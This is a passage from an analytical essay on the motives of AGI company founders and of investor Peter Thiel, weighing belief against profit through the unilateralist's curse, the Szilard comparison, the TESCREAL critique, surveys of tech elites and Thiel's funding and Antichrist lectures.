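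Nobody has built AGI before, so no founder can check his 6% against a track record. He has to estimate his own prudence and his rivals' recklessness, and people are bad at both. Even if everyone were honest and unbiased on average, there would still be a selection effect, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When many people could each take some step alone, the one who takes it is likely to be whoever has most overestimated its value. If twenty capable people consider starting an AI company, some will overestimate how much safer they would be than their rivals, and others will underestimate it. Those who think they'd be no safer won't start one, so those who do will, on average, have overestimated how much safer they would be.

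A founder can avoid this problem by caring mainly about speed. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would quickly end death, which is an extreme assumption, getting it a year earlier would save as many people alive today as cutting extinction risk by three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who counts only those people could accept some extra danger to get AGI sooner, even if he weren't the most careful builder. Amodei has a personal reason to find this argument compelling, because his father died in 2006 of an illness that became largely curable within a few years.

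### The founders' own reasons

All five founders now say that AI far more capable than today's is possible and close. They differ most on why they should be the ones to build it.

**Amodei** gives the fullest answer, and it is mostly about danger. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is about benefits, and suggests that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. But he thinks the benefits will largely follow if the technology goes well, and he wants careful people in the lead to make sure it does. His behaviour in private fits this. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in *The Information*, describes him rejecting a suggestion that Anthropic advertise AI's benefits in fields such as drug discovery. He said other companies had done that kind of thing, but this was more existential.

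**Altman** has moved in the other direction. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *The Gentle Singularity*, his essay of June 2025, is mainly about cheap intelligence and energy making people much richer. He still wanted developers to solve alignment first and then distribute superintelligence widely. But he has almost stopped making the argument from his 2015 email that the wrong company might win. OpenAI's lead had made that argument less useful to him, and by then his critics were using it against OpenAI.

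VandeHei, summarising Roose, calls Altman "the seller" and describes him as gifted at working out what people want and at believing in scaling without limit. He also reports that many former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things. Roose is unsure what Altman wants all this for. Several of the former colleagues are now competitors or opponents, so their complaints deserve some scepticism, but if they are even half right, Altman's essays are weaker evidence of his beliefs than Amodei's are of his.

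**Hassabis**, who says he started out of curiosity about intelligence, didn't need the inevitability argument in 2010 because hardly anyone else was trying. According to Roose, he expected modern AI to be developed in a laboratory overseen by scientists and world leaders, who would show it to the public once it had solved some big problems. He also doubted that scaling up language models would get there. He was wrong on both counts and kept going, so his original idea of how AGI should arrive can't be his only reason for staying in the race.

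**Musk** was warning about AI before he funded any of these labs except DeepMind. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In March 2023, about two weeks after incorporating xAI, he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. xAI's official purpose is to understand the universe. Musk argues that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would be safer than rivals' models, which he says are trained to be politically correct.

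He has also given a much less high-minded reason. In 2025 he told an audience of young founders that AI was going to happen with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. A few weeks later, at the launch of the Grok 4 model, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone trying to sound responsible would be unlikely to say that, so it is better evidence of his motives than the mission statement. Wanting to see what happens also doesn't require the fourth belief, that he would build AI better than others.

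**Zuckerberg** fits the chain from belief to building least well. In 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible". When he announced in January 2024 that Meta would pursue general intelligence, he told *The Verge* that the company needed it for the products it wanted to build, and that stating the goal mattered because the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems. He didn't offer a philosophy until July 2025, when he wrote in a letter that Meta would give everyone a "personal superintelligence", while others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally and leave humanity living on handouts. Two months later he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk.

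Each of these men tends to blame his competitors for what he sees as the main danger. Amodei worries about carelessness, Musk about dishonest machines, and Zuckerberg about central control, while Altman in 2015 worried about Google. These fears may have led them all into the business, but each man may also have noticed the danger that made his own company look necessary.

### Amodei and Szilard

According to VandeHei, Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. His hero is Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and he has compared himself to Szilard. Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results secret, drafted the letter from Einstein to Roosevelt that led to the Manhattan Project, and then fought to restrain the use of the bomb. Amodei concludes from this that once people know how to build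 such a weapon, a responsible country has to build or control it before someone worse does. Roose can't tell whether Amodei has China or Altman in mind.

Szilard's life supports both halves of Amodei's position, because he feared the technology and still pushed for it. Nobody seriously thinks he was after money, and his example shows that the chain of four beliefs can move a person to act.

The comparison is less favorable to Amodei as a guide to what he should do, because Szilard began by trying to slow things down. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish their measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, concluded that it wouldn't work, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but secrecy may have done more against Germany than haste did.

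Amodei tried secrecy too. Z Finance reports that at OpenAI he pushed for reviews of research that might be dangerous to share, and made much of his team's code private, while the organisation encouraged openness. Yet unlike Szilard, who withheld the graphite result, Amodei and his colleagues published the scaling laws for language models in January 2020, showing anyone with enough money how to improve them.

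Szilard also never controlled the project he had started. The army ran it, and General Groves distrusted Szilard enough to draft an order to intern him. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it never reached Truman. Amodei could reasonably conclude that Szilard's mistake was to hand over control, and that someone with the same fears should keep it. But he would then need to be sure of his own judgement, and Szilard's experience is no evidence that Amodei's judgement is sound.

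### Critics who see an ideology of salvation

In *The AGI Chronicles*, Roose treats the founders' beliefs as powerful and mostly sincere. NPR described the book's subject as a "quasi-religious pursuit" in *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026). An Anthropic investor told *The Information* that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a CEO. Amodei himself warns against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way", so he evidently knows that beliefs about AI can look religious. Other writers go further and argue that the founders' beliefs are a harmful ideology with a history.

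The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they say overlap in history, membership and aims:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to surpass human biological limits.
- **Extropianism:** a movement of the late 1980s that looked forward to endless growth and very long lives.
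- **Singularitarianism:** machines will soon improve themselves explosively, and people should work to make that go well.
- **Cosmism:** humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism:** a community, centred on Yudkowsky's writings, that tries to reason better and worries about AI.
- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can.
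- **Longtermism:** positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. In their account, the hope of improving the human stock moved from selective breeding to technological enhancement, and then to superintelligent machines and vast populations of digital people. Believers who expect a utopia on that scale can justify almost any harm in the present. Gebru and Torres argue that the movement has kept many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, and that its members avoid accountability by talking about safety and benefit to humanity.

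Gebru and Torres also make a separate engineering argument. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined use. AGI by definition has no defined use, so nobody can build it the way engineers build safe things, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on specific tasks for which they can write safety tests.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, covers much of the same ground in *More Everything Forever* (2025) and adds the dream of settling space. He calls the shared beliefs an "ideology of technological salvation" and thinks they appeal to rich technologists because they reduce every problem to one that technology can solve, suit an industry that has to keep growing, and promise transcendence, including an escape from death. On this view, the founders hold the ideology partly because it is profitable,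 so belief and profit aren't competing explanations. Becker would have a harder time explaining a founder whose beliefs cost him money. He could still say the founder was seeking transcendence, but that flexibility is a weakness of the theory.

For *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao interviewed around 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. She reports that Sutskever led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI", burned a wooden effigy that stood for an AI with bad intentions, and talked about building a bunker before OpenAI released AGI. Hao divides the believers into boomers, who expect utopia, and doomers, who fear extinction. She thinks both groups ended up strengthening OpenAI because both regarded AGI as the only thing that mattered.

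Hao thinks OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism and then turned into a way of consolidating resources. It attracts talented people, justifies raising enormous sums and dismissing objections, and is vague enough for the leadership to reinterpret as needed. This account fits the sociology of expectations, and it means the mission can have these effects even when no one at the top believes in it. But Hao's evidence is much better on how the mission functions than on what Altman privately thinks, since he didn't give her an interview.

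Others doubt that the beliefs matter much. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI took up the term AGI in the 2010s as shorthand for machines that would rival people, and later made it central to their marketing. Zuckerberg's remark about recruiting supports this view for Meta. It fits DeepMind less well, because its founders adopted AGI as a goal when it was bad marketing. One of them, Shane Legg, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel several years before the company existed.

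### Where the TESCREAL label falls short

A guest on the podcast *The Last Invention* says the people who want to accelerate AI and those who expect it to kill everyone both trace back to the Extropians. So Gebru and Torres are probably right about the shared ancestry. But the two groups disagree about whether to build AGI. Yudkowsky has been close to at least four of the seven ideologies and wants a worldwide ban. In November 2023, two directors with ties to effective altruism voted to fire Altman from OpenAI. Gebru and Torres's label fits people on both sides, so it can't explain why some of them build AGI.

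Longtermism gives its followers a reason to go slowly. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that if future people count as much as people alive today, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who believed this would accept almost any delay that made AI safer. Racing makes sense for a longtermist only if he also believes that rivals won't wait, and none of the seven ideologies includes that belief.

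Gebru and Torres could reply that the two sides in this quarrel hold related beliefs, and that both helped to make AGI seem like the most important project in the world. That reply is strong, but it makes TESCREAL a better explanation of how AGI became a goal for the field than of why any particular founder pursues it.

The eugenic origins of these ideas prove less than Gebru and Torres suggest. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all eugenicists who helped create much of modern statistics, and nobody rejects statistics for that reason. Claims about attitudes today need more recent evidence. There is some, such as a racist email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023, but Bostrom doesn't run an AI company.

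The evidence about what the founders believe is patchy. Globaia, which publishes a simplified guide to the seven ideologies, notes that not everyone associated with them holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

- Musk wrote in 2022 that a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill was "a close match for my philosophy".
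- Altman predicted in 2017 that humans would merge with machines, and paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for uploading. He has also called effective altruism "an incredibly flawed movement".
- Amodei's sister and co-founder, Daniela, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist, and rich supporters of the movement financed Anthropic early on. She said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term.
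- For Hassabis the links run mainly through Legg and early investors, and for Zuckerberg there is very little.

Only Altman and Musk have personally and explicitly endorsed something on the list, and neither has said that it is why he builds AI. Thiel has more developed philosophical views than any of the others, but he invests in AI and worries that there is too little of it.

### What surveys and word counts can establish

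In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) tried to find out what technology leaders generally believe, which anecdotes about five men can't show. They asked the 100 richest people in technology on *Forbes*'s 2017 list for interviews, but only one agreed. So they collected published texts instead: 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified English-language accounts, mission statements from 60 foundations, and 17 letters explaining why the writer had joined the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth. They compared the tweets with an equal number from ordinary American users, and the letters with those of other very rich signatories.

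The software counted words and ignored grammar and context. The technology elite used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets, compared with 2,267 for ordinary users, and used positive language about the future. In the letters, they used about half as many religious words as other rich donors. They often promised to make the world a better place, but other very rich people did so just as much, which suggests that billionaires in any industry explain themselves partly by talking about a mission.

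The finding about merit is less reliable than it looks because the list of merit words includes "value", "edge", "plus" and any word beginning with "great", which was one of the two words the elite used most. A tweet about a company's great new product therefore counts as a sign of belief in meritocracy. The list of democracy words similarly includes "popular" and "conference".

Brockmann and colleagues also say that the elite are logically inconsistent, because the elite's tweets linked power with money (a correlation of 0.21) and power with democracy (0.11), but hardly linked money with democracy (0.01). These correlations are not inconsistent, since the first two would allow the third to lie anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.99. The correlation between money and democracy was only 0.05 for ordinary users.

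The study is still a useful check on grand claims. A computer could distinguish an elite tweet from an ordinary one about 80% of the time, but all the topics and emotions the researchers had thought important explained only 5% of the difference. The data end in March 2019, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were not nearly rich enough to be on the list. Public relations staff may have written some of the tweets.

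In *The Solutionist Ethic and the Spirit of Digital Capitalism*, Oliver Nachtwey and Timo Seidl identified a more specific belief, a "solutionist" ethic which holds that the world's great problems have technical solutions and that an entrepreneur does good by solving them at a profit. They used machine learning and close reading to compare texts by leading technology entrepreneurs with articles from *Wired* and the *Harvard Business Review*, and found the ethic most prominent among the entrepreneurs. Nachtwey and Seidl borrow from Max Weber the idea that capitalists need moral reasons for what they do. If they're right, founders with this outlook wouldn't normally feel they had to choose between mission and money. But the two researchers also studied public justifications, which Mills would have called a vocabulary of motive.

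Surveys get closer to founders' private opinions. For a 2019 paper, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra questioned more than 600 technology founders and executives and compared them with political donors and the general public. The entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution, social questions and global trade, but conservative on regulation and unions, a combination rare among other rich groups. These views don't look like pure self-interest, since many of the entrepreneurs favoured higher taxes on people like themselves. Their dislike of regulation suits their business, but the researchers found a similar pattern among Stanford computer science students, who had no companies to protect.

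Employees are more varied. *The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) used European Social Survey data from 2012–2020 and found that technology workers were liberal, individualistic and open to change, but neither a completely distinct group nor a uniform one.

Unlike these researchers, Anthropic asked about AGI, putting mostly the same questions to its own staff and to American adults in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It also reports that when the researchers entered each person's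 answers into an economic model, the median forecast for American economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

The staff clearly hold the first of the four beliefs. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment. The researchers think the gap comes from different experience of AI rather than different theories of the economy. The survey results fit that explanation, but they also fit two less flattering ones: believers apply for jobs at Anthropic, and people who own shares in a company tend to expect great things from it. Asking new employees the same questions on their first day and again two years later would help distinguish the three explanations.

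The public's answers weaken the claim that the founders are a cult, because a belief that two in five American adults share is hardly esoteric. The public still disagrees with insiders about whether AI will be good for them. Wiblin summarises an interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, whose surveys found a "night and day" gap between an apprehensive public and optimistic experts.

### Belief before the money

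Most of the founders held the first two beliefs before there was any prospect of serious money from AGI. Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. Musk and Altman were calling AI a threat to humanity in 2014 and 2015, before OpenAI existed. In 2017, while working at a nonprofit with no product, Amodei wrote an internal paper arguing that intelligence was mostly a matter of scale. Zuckerberg is the exception, since he had his company and his fortune long before he took up superintelligence.

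The best evidence of what Amodei believes is what he did when he had no reason to think outsiders would hear of it. At OpenAI, according to Z Finance, he wrote memos on a computer that wasn't connected to any network and handed out printed copies. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that the model might reach the level of AGI, and their concern delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. GPT-3 turned out to be far from AGI, but a team that was only pretending to believe in AGI would not have delayed the investment over that possibility.

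None of this shows that the fourth belief also came first. Altman was using religious language before OpenAI existed, and he wasn't using it about AI. In 2013, when he advised start-ups for a living, he wrote that the most successful founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion", and find at some point that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. Whatever he later came to believe about AGI, he already knew that a mission could help a company succeed.

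Anthropic's idea of its own role also changed as it raised money. In March 2023 the company wrote that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had held back its first Claude model in 2022. In April 2023 *TechCrunch* obtained an investor document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Both statements could be sincere. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, after Anthropic held Claude back, so by the following spring holding back no longer prevented a race. In November 2026 d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, accused the company of bringing closer the apocalypse it claimed to be averting.

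## Why Peter Thiel backs AI and space companies

Peter Thiel has given money both to people who warn that AI could destroy humanity and to companies that build it. He doesn't run an AGI company. He made his first fortune as a co-founder of PayPal, and he is now a venture capitalist, a political donor and the chairman of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. He has been publishing his ideas for more than twenty years, so we can compare what he believed with what he was funding at the time.

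### Where the money went

| Date | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| From 2004 | Palantir, which he co-founded | About $30 million in its early years, from Thiel and his venture firm, Founders Fund |
| From 2006 | Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group on the dangers of AI | About $1.6 million in gifts |
| 2008 | Seasteading Institute, which promotes settlements at sea | $500,000 as a first gift |
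| 2008 | SpaceX | $20 million from Founders Fund |
| 2010–11 | DeepMind | About £1.4 million |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Part of the $1 billion that donors promised; his own share is not public |
| 2025 | Anduril, which makes AI-guided weapons | $1 billion from Founders Fund |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Founders Fund helped to lead a $30 billion round; its own share is not public |

Founders Fund invests other people's money as well as Thiel's, and his partners make many of the decisions. Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, led the SpaceX deal. So the fund's holdings are weaker evidence of what Thiel wants than his gifts are. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* notes that he has also supported anti-ageing research and that he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013.

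One of Thiel's gifts led to an investment. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg went to the Singularity Institute's annual conference largely to meet Thiel, the institute's main backer. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of pitching their company, and Thiel invited them both back.

Thiel's best-known sale came between July and September 2025, when his hedge fund, Thiel Macro, sold all 537,742 of its shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Bloomberg Law's *Peter Thiel’s Fund Sold Off Entire Nvidia Stake Last Quarter* (2025) valued them at about $100 million, and Bove (2026) puts the stake at roughly 40% of the fund's portfolio. *Peter Thiel's $85 Million Nvidia Exit Was a Bet* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the shares later rose 28% above the price range in which he could have sold, but that they had lost all of that gain by November 2026.

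The sale is weak evidence of Thiel's view of AI. *How the Tech World Turned Evil* (Noah, 2026) puts his fortune at $29 billion, and $100 million is about a third of one per cent of that. A few months after selling, Thiel said his working assumption was that the AI boom would continue.

### Technology as an escape from politics

In April 2009 Cato Unbound (2009) published Thiel's essay *The Education of a Libertarian*. He wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Free markets weren't popular with voters, and governments had answered a crisis caused by too much debt with more debt and more government. Libertarians should therefore look for "an escape from politics in all its forms". Since no free places remained on Earth, technology would have to create some, and he discussed three candidates:

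- **Cyberspace.** PayPal's founders had wanted a currency beyond government control, and Facebook let people form communities across borders. But an escape into a virtual world might be imaginary.
- **Outer space.** It offered limitless room, but rockets had improved little since the 1960s. He didn't expect the libertarian future of science fiction before the second half of this century.
- **The sea.** The technology for floating settlements was less certain than the internet but "much more realistic than space travel".

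AI wasn't on the list, although he had been funding the Singularity Institute for about three years.

Thiel thought seasteading was closer than space settlement, but he didn't spend accordingly. Eight months before the essay, Founders Fund had invested forty times as much in SpaceX as he first gave to the Seasteading Institute. The ratio is weak evidence of his priorities, because rockets cost more than a think tank and an investment isn't a gift. Still, someone who mainly wanted to escape would have spent more on seasteading. He did have a real interest in escape. According to Reason, people at his investment firm had been debating how to find a "freer space" before they met the founder of the seasteading movement. By 2017 Thiel was saying that floating cities weren't yet feasible, and he had meanwhile chosen a more conventional escape by becoming a citizen of New Zealand.

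The essay also rejects the idea that nobody can stop AI, one of the beliefs that led Altman and Amodei to start companies. Thiel warned against supposing that technology has "a momentum or will of its own", and described a deadly race between technology and politics that either might win. He has worried ever since that somebody could stop technological progress.

### Stagnation since about 1970

Thiel's second big idea is that technology has stagnated. Computers and communications kept improving, but progress slowed from about 1970 in energy, transport, medicine and most other fields that deal with physical things. Founders Fund complained in a 2011 manifesto that "we wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", referring to the maximum length of a tweet at the time.

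Economists have found a slowdown too. Robert Gordon estimates that American productivity, after allowing for extra labour and capital, grew by almost 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970 and about a third as fast afterwards. The cause is harder to establish. Gordon thinks inventions like electricity and the combustion engine could only happen once. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), Thiel instead blamed fear, describing a delayed reaction to nuclear weapons that turned into environmentalism, regulation and a general dislike of risk in the 1970s.

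In a *New York Times* interview with Ross Douthat in June 2025, Thiel said that people landed on the Moon in July 1969, Woodstock began three weeks later, and the hippies won. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, objects that the winners were Nixon, Reagan and Thatcher, who cut taxes and regulation, as Thiel recommends. By Thiel's own account, the stagnation continued. He answers that Reagan and Thatcher gave their economies a one-time lift that hid the problem. That's possible, but then he concedes that deregulation on their scale didn't end the stagnation. His argument requires fear to be the main cause of the stagnation, because if inventors had used up the easy ideas, defeating the regulators wouldn't bring back fast growth.

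An investor who believed all this would back companies that build physical things. SpaceX and Anduril fit, and the SpaceX investment came three years before the manifesto. But in 2004 Thiel also put $500,000 into Facebook, just the sort of company the manifesto mocked, and he eventually took out more than $1 billion.

### The case for monopoly

*Zero to One*, which Thiel wrote with Blake Masters in 2014, is a guide to start-ups built around an unusual defence of monopoly. It compares Google with American airlines, which in 2012 had about three times Google's revenue but earned only 37 cents of profit per passenger trip, while Google kept 21% of its revenue as profit. Airlines sell nearly the same thing, so competition drives down their profits, whereas Google had no close rival in search.

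Thiel concludes that a founder should find a small market, dominate it, and expand from there. He means a monopoly that comes from making a product so much better that nobody offers a substitute, and whose profits let the company plan years ahead and think about more than money. But a dominant company can also use its profits to keep better products out. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search.

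Thiel's dislike of competition comes partly from René Girard, who taught at Stanford when Thiel was there. Girard argued that people learn what to want by copying one another, so rivals come to want the same things and grow more alike. Some critics also trace Thiel's politics to Girard, but Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* finds that link unconvincing.

Founders Fund has invested in several AI laboratories that are a few months apart and sell similar models, although *Zero to One* would steer an investor away from such companies. Thiel told The Spectator that he didn't like how AI favoured bigger companies, which might capture most of the returns. But that market power also attracts him as an investor. Later in the same interview, he said that big technology companies were perhaps too powerful, but that from the inside "that's the great sort of business that one wants to build".

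### AI as the exception

Thiel told Douthat that AI was the one large exception to stagnation, but his estimate of its effect was modest by the standards of the field. He compared AI to the internet in the late 1990s and said it might add about a percentage point a year to growth without ending the stagnation. He also doubted that a shortage of intelligence had been holding science back. In December 2025 he said he had long been "allergic to AI" as a buzzword, and expected the technology to replace more labour than it helped. But if nothing else was growing, he said, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

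His case for AI is therefore political. He told the Hoover Institution in October 2024 that leaving dangerous technologies undeveloped was even more dangerous than developing them, because without growth people fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and politics becomes nastier and more authoritarian. Someone who believes that has a reason to finance AI even if it turns out to be merely useful.

In the best-known moment of the Douthat interview, Douthat asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Thiel then said yes, but added that he wanted to "radically solve these problems", and went on to talk about overcoming death. Heer takes the pause as a sign that billionaires are sick of their own species, while WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a Christian commentary, says that of course Thiel wants humanity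 to survive. The pause can't settle the matter, but Thiel's record points to a narrower explanation, that the question isn't simple for him because he has wanted for at least twenty years to change what people are. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to anti-ageing research, and his 2009 essay opposed "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual".

Thiel also told Douthat that 2024 was the year Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political project. According to Thiel, Hassabis once told Musk that a superhuman AI could follow people there, and years later Musk concluded there was nowhere to escape to. This account is secondhand, and Musk has his own version of his plans. But it shows that Thiel was still judging Mars by whether it could be a refuge from governments, as he had in 2009.

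### Fear as the road to world government

In September and October 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who rules the world shortly before it ends. He repeated them in Rome in March 2026. The Catholic universities first associated with the Rome event all denied official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. He has also written two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine *First Things*.

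Thiel starts with two old novels about the Antichrist, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which one man takes over the world with no explanation beyond his hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons made such a takeover plausible, because people who fear the end of the world will accept almost any government that promises to prevent it. First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World* traces the idea to *One World or None*, a 1946 propaganda film that demanded international control of atomic energy.

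Thiel's modern example is Bostrom, who has written that effective global governance may be necessary to control dangerous technologies. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that a government would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop everyone from building AI. A state that powerful would have no rivals and nobody could leave it, and he suspected that its taxes would be high.

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives the fullest account of the San Francisco series. Thiel said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He considered America both the most likely seat of a world state and the most likely *katechon*, a biblical term for whatever holds the Antichrist back. He said tax treaties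 and financial surveillance were features of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money".

Thiel's warning about fear has some merit, since governments do use emergencies to take powers they are slow to give back. But he also argues that the Antichrist deserves more worry than nuclear war or AI because nobody is worried about him. Neglect is a reason to look into a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. In 1963 governments agreed to stop most nuclear tests, and in 1987 they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Neither agreement led to a world state.

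### Conviction or convenience

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". Noah thinks rich Americans have seldom presented their economic interests so openly as a religious duty. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, connect Thiel's lectures with investors' anxiety about an AI bubble.

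Thiel's theology predates the AI boom. He was lecturing on Girard, the German jurist Carl Schmitt and the apocalypse in 2004, and Farrow says in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order* quotes a 2015 essay in which Thiel already presented technological progress as a religious task. Lichtenberg finds the doctrine suspiciously convenient but doesn't think that makes it insincere. Neither does Lonsdale in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, though he is an old friend and colleague of Thiel's.

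Thiel has changed how he applies it, though, in a way that suits him. In the 2004 lecture he proposed secret cooperation among intelligence services to achieve "a truly global pax Americana". He was setting up Palantir at the time, and the CIA's venture fund was an early investor. Two decades later he was warning against a world state built on surveillance while still serving as Palantir's chairman. Douthat asked him whether Palantir's technology might be useful to the Antichrist. Thiel has long maintained that better software lets governments catch terrorists with less intrusion. But Palantir is the most dangerous thing he owns by his own theory, because he can't guarantee how a future government would use its software.

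Thiel's turn against Yudkowsky is easier to defend. When Thiel began donating to the Singularity Institute, it hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky later gave up on that and began asking governments for a worldwide ban, so Thiel can fairly say that the programme he now opposes is not the one he funded. But by then a ban would also have cost him a great deal of money.

We would learn more from beliefs that have hurt his interests, but there are few. He complains about the concentration of AI while owning part of it. According to Reason, he worries that Vice President J.D. Vance, whose Senate campaign he financed, is "too close to the Pope". His Antichrist lectures have brought him ridicule and, in Rome, embarrassment. According to The Spectator's *Can Peter Thiel stop the Antichrist?*, he said in 2026 that identifying and defeating the Antichrist was the most important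 thing he could do with his money. But lectures cost little, and he is not known to have spent anything on that goal comparable to his stakes in Palantir and SpaceX.

Thiel's wish for attention may explain some of his lecturing. *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* (d'Ancona) calls him a showman as hungry for clicks as Donald Trump. Thiel partly admitted this when he told his audience that secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick", a remark quoted from the recordings in *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025). But a desire to control AGI, or to be the man who built it, does not explain his investments well. He has backed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals, and has never tried to run any of them.

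Money explains Thiel's investments better than his beliefs do, including some that look like acts of faith. Founders Fund invested in SpaceX in 2008, just after the company had failed for the third time to reach orbit. But venture funds depend on rare, enormous successes. If the partners thought SpaceX had a 5% chance of returning a hundred times their money, a $20 million investment had an expected payout of $100 million, and they didn't need to care about space to make it. Thiel's beliefs probably made him more willing to listen to people other investors considered cranks, like Musk in 2008 and Hassabis in 2010, and without those beliefs he might never have met Hassabis.

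When Thiel's ideas have conflicted with a promising investment, he has usually made the investment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to slow down together with help from governments, which is close to what Thiel warns about in his lectures. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested in Anthropic five months after the lectures began.

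## Power, recognition and the charge of megalomania

Thiel is content to own part of an AI company and let someone else run it. Most founders also want to run their companies, but few do so for long. In *The founder's dilemma*, the business scholar Noam Wasserman (2008) describes a choice between being "rich" and being "king". A start-up needs money and experienced managers, and the people who supply them want a say in return. Founders who agree tend to end up with a smaller share of a more valuable company, and often lose their jobs. In the 212 American start-ups Wasserman analysed, half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old.

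### What control costs a founder

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, measured the trade-off in 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held more than half the seats on the board. By his reckoning, each point went with a valuation 17 to 22% lower. (His statistics actually imply 15 to 18%. The larger figures are how much more a company was worth with one point less.)

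The gap may arise because founders who refuse to share control put off the people who would have made the company grow. Or investors may take no interest in weak companies, which leaves the founders in control. About half the companies answered the survey more than once, and Wasserman found the same pattern when he compared each of these companies at different times. That rules out lasting differences between companies as the cause, but not changes in a company's prospects.

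One of his examples is Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five board seats. The board replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could never have done as well, but he regretted losing his position. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and kept control of the board, as we would expect of someone who preferred being king. New Relic eventually sold for $6.5 billion, so it isn't clear that keeping control cost him any money.

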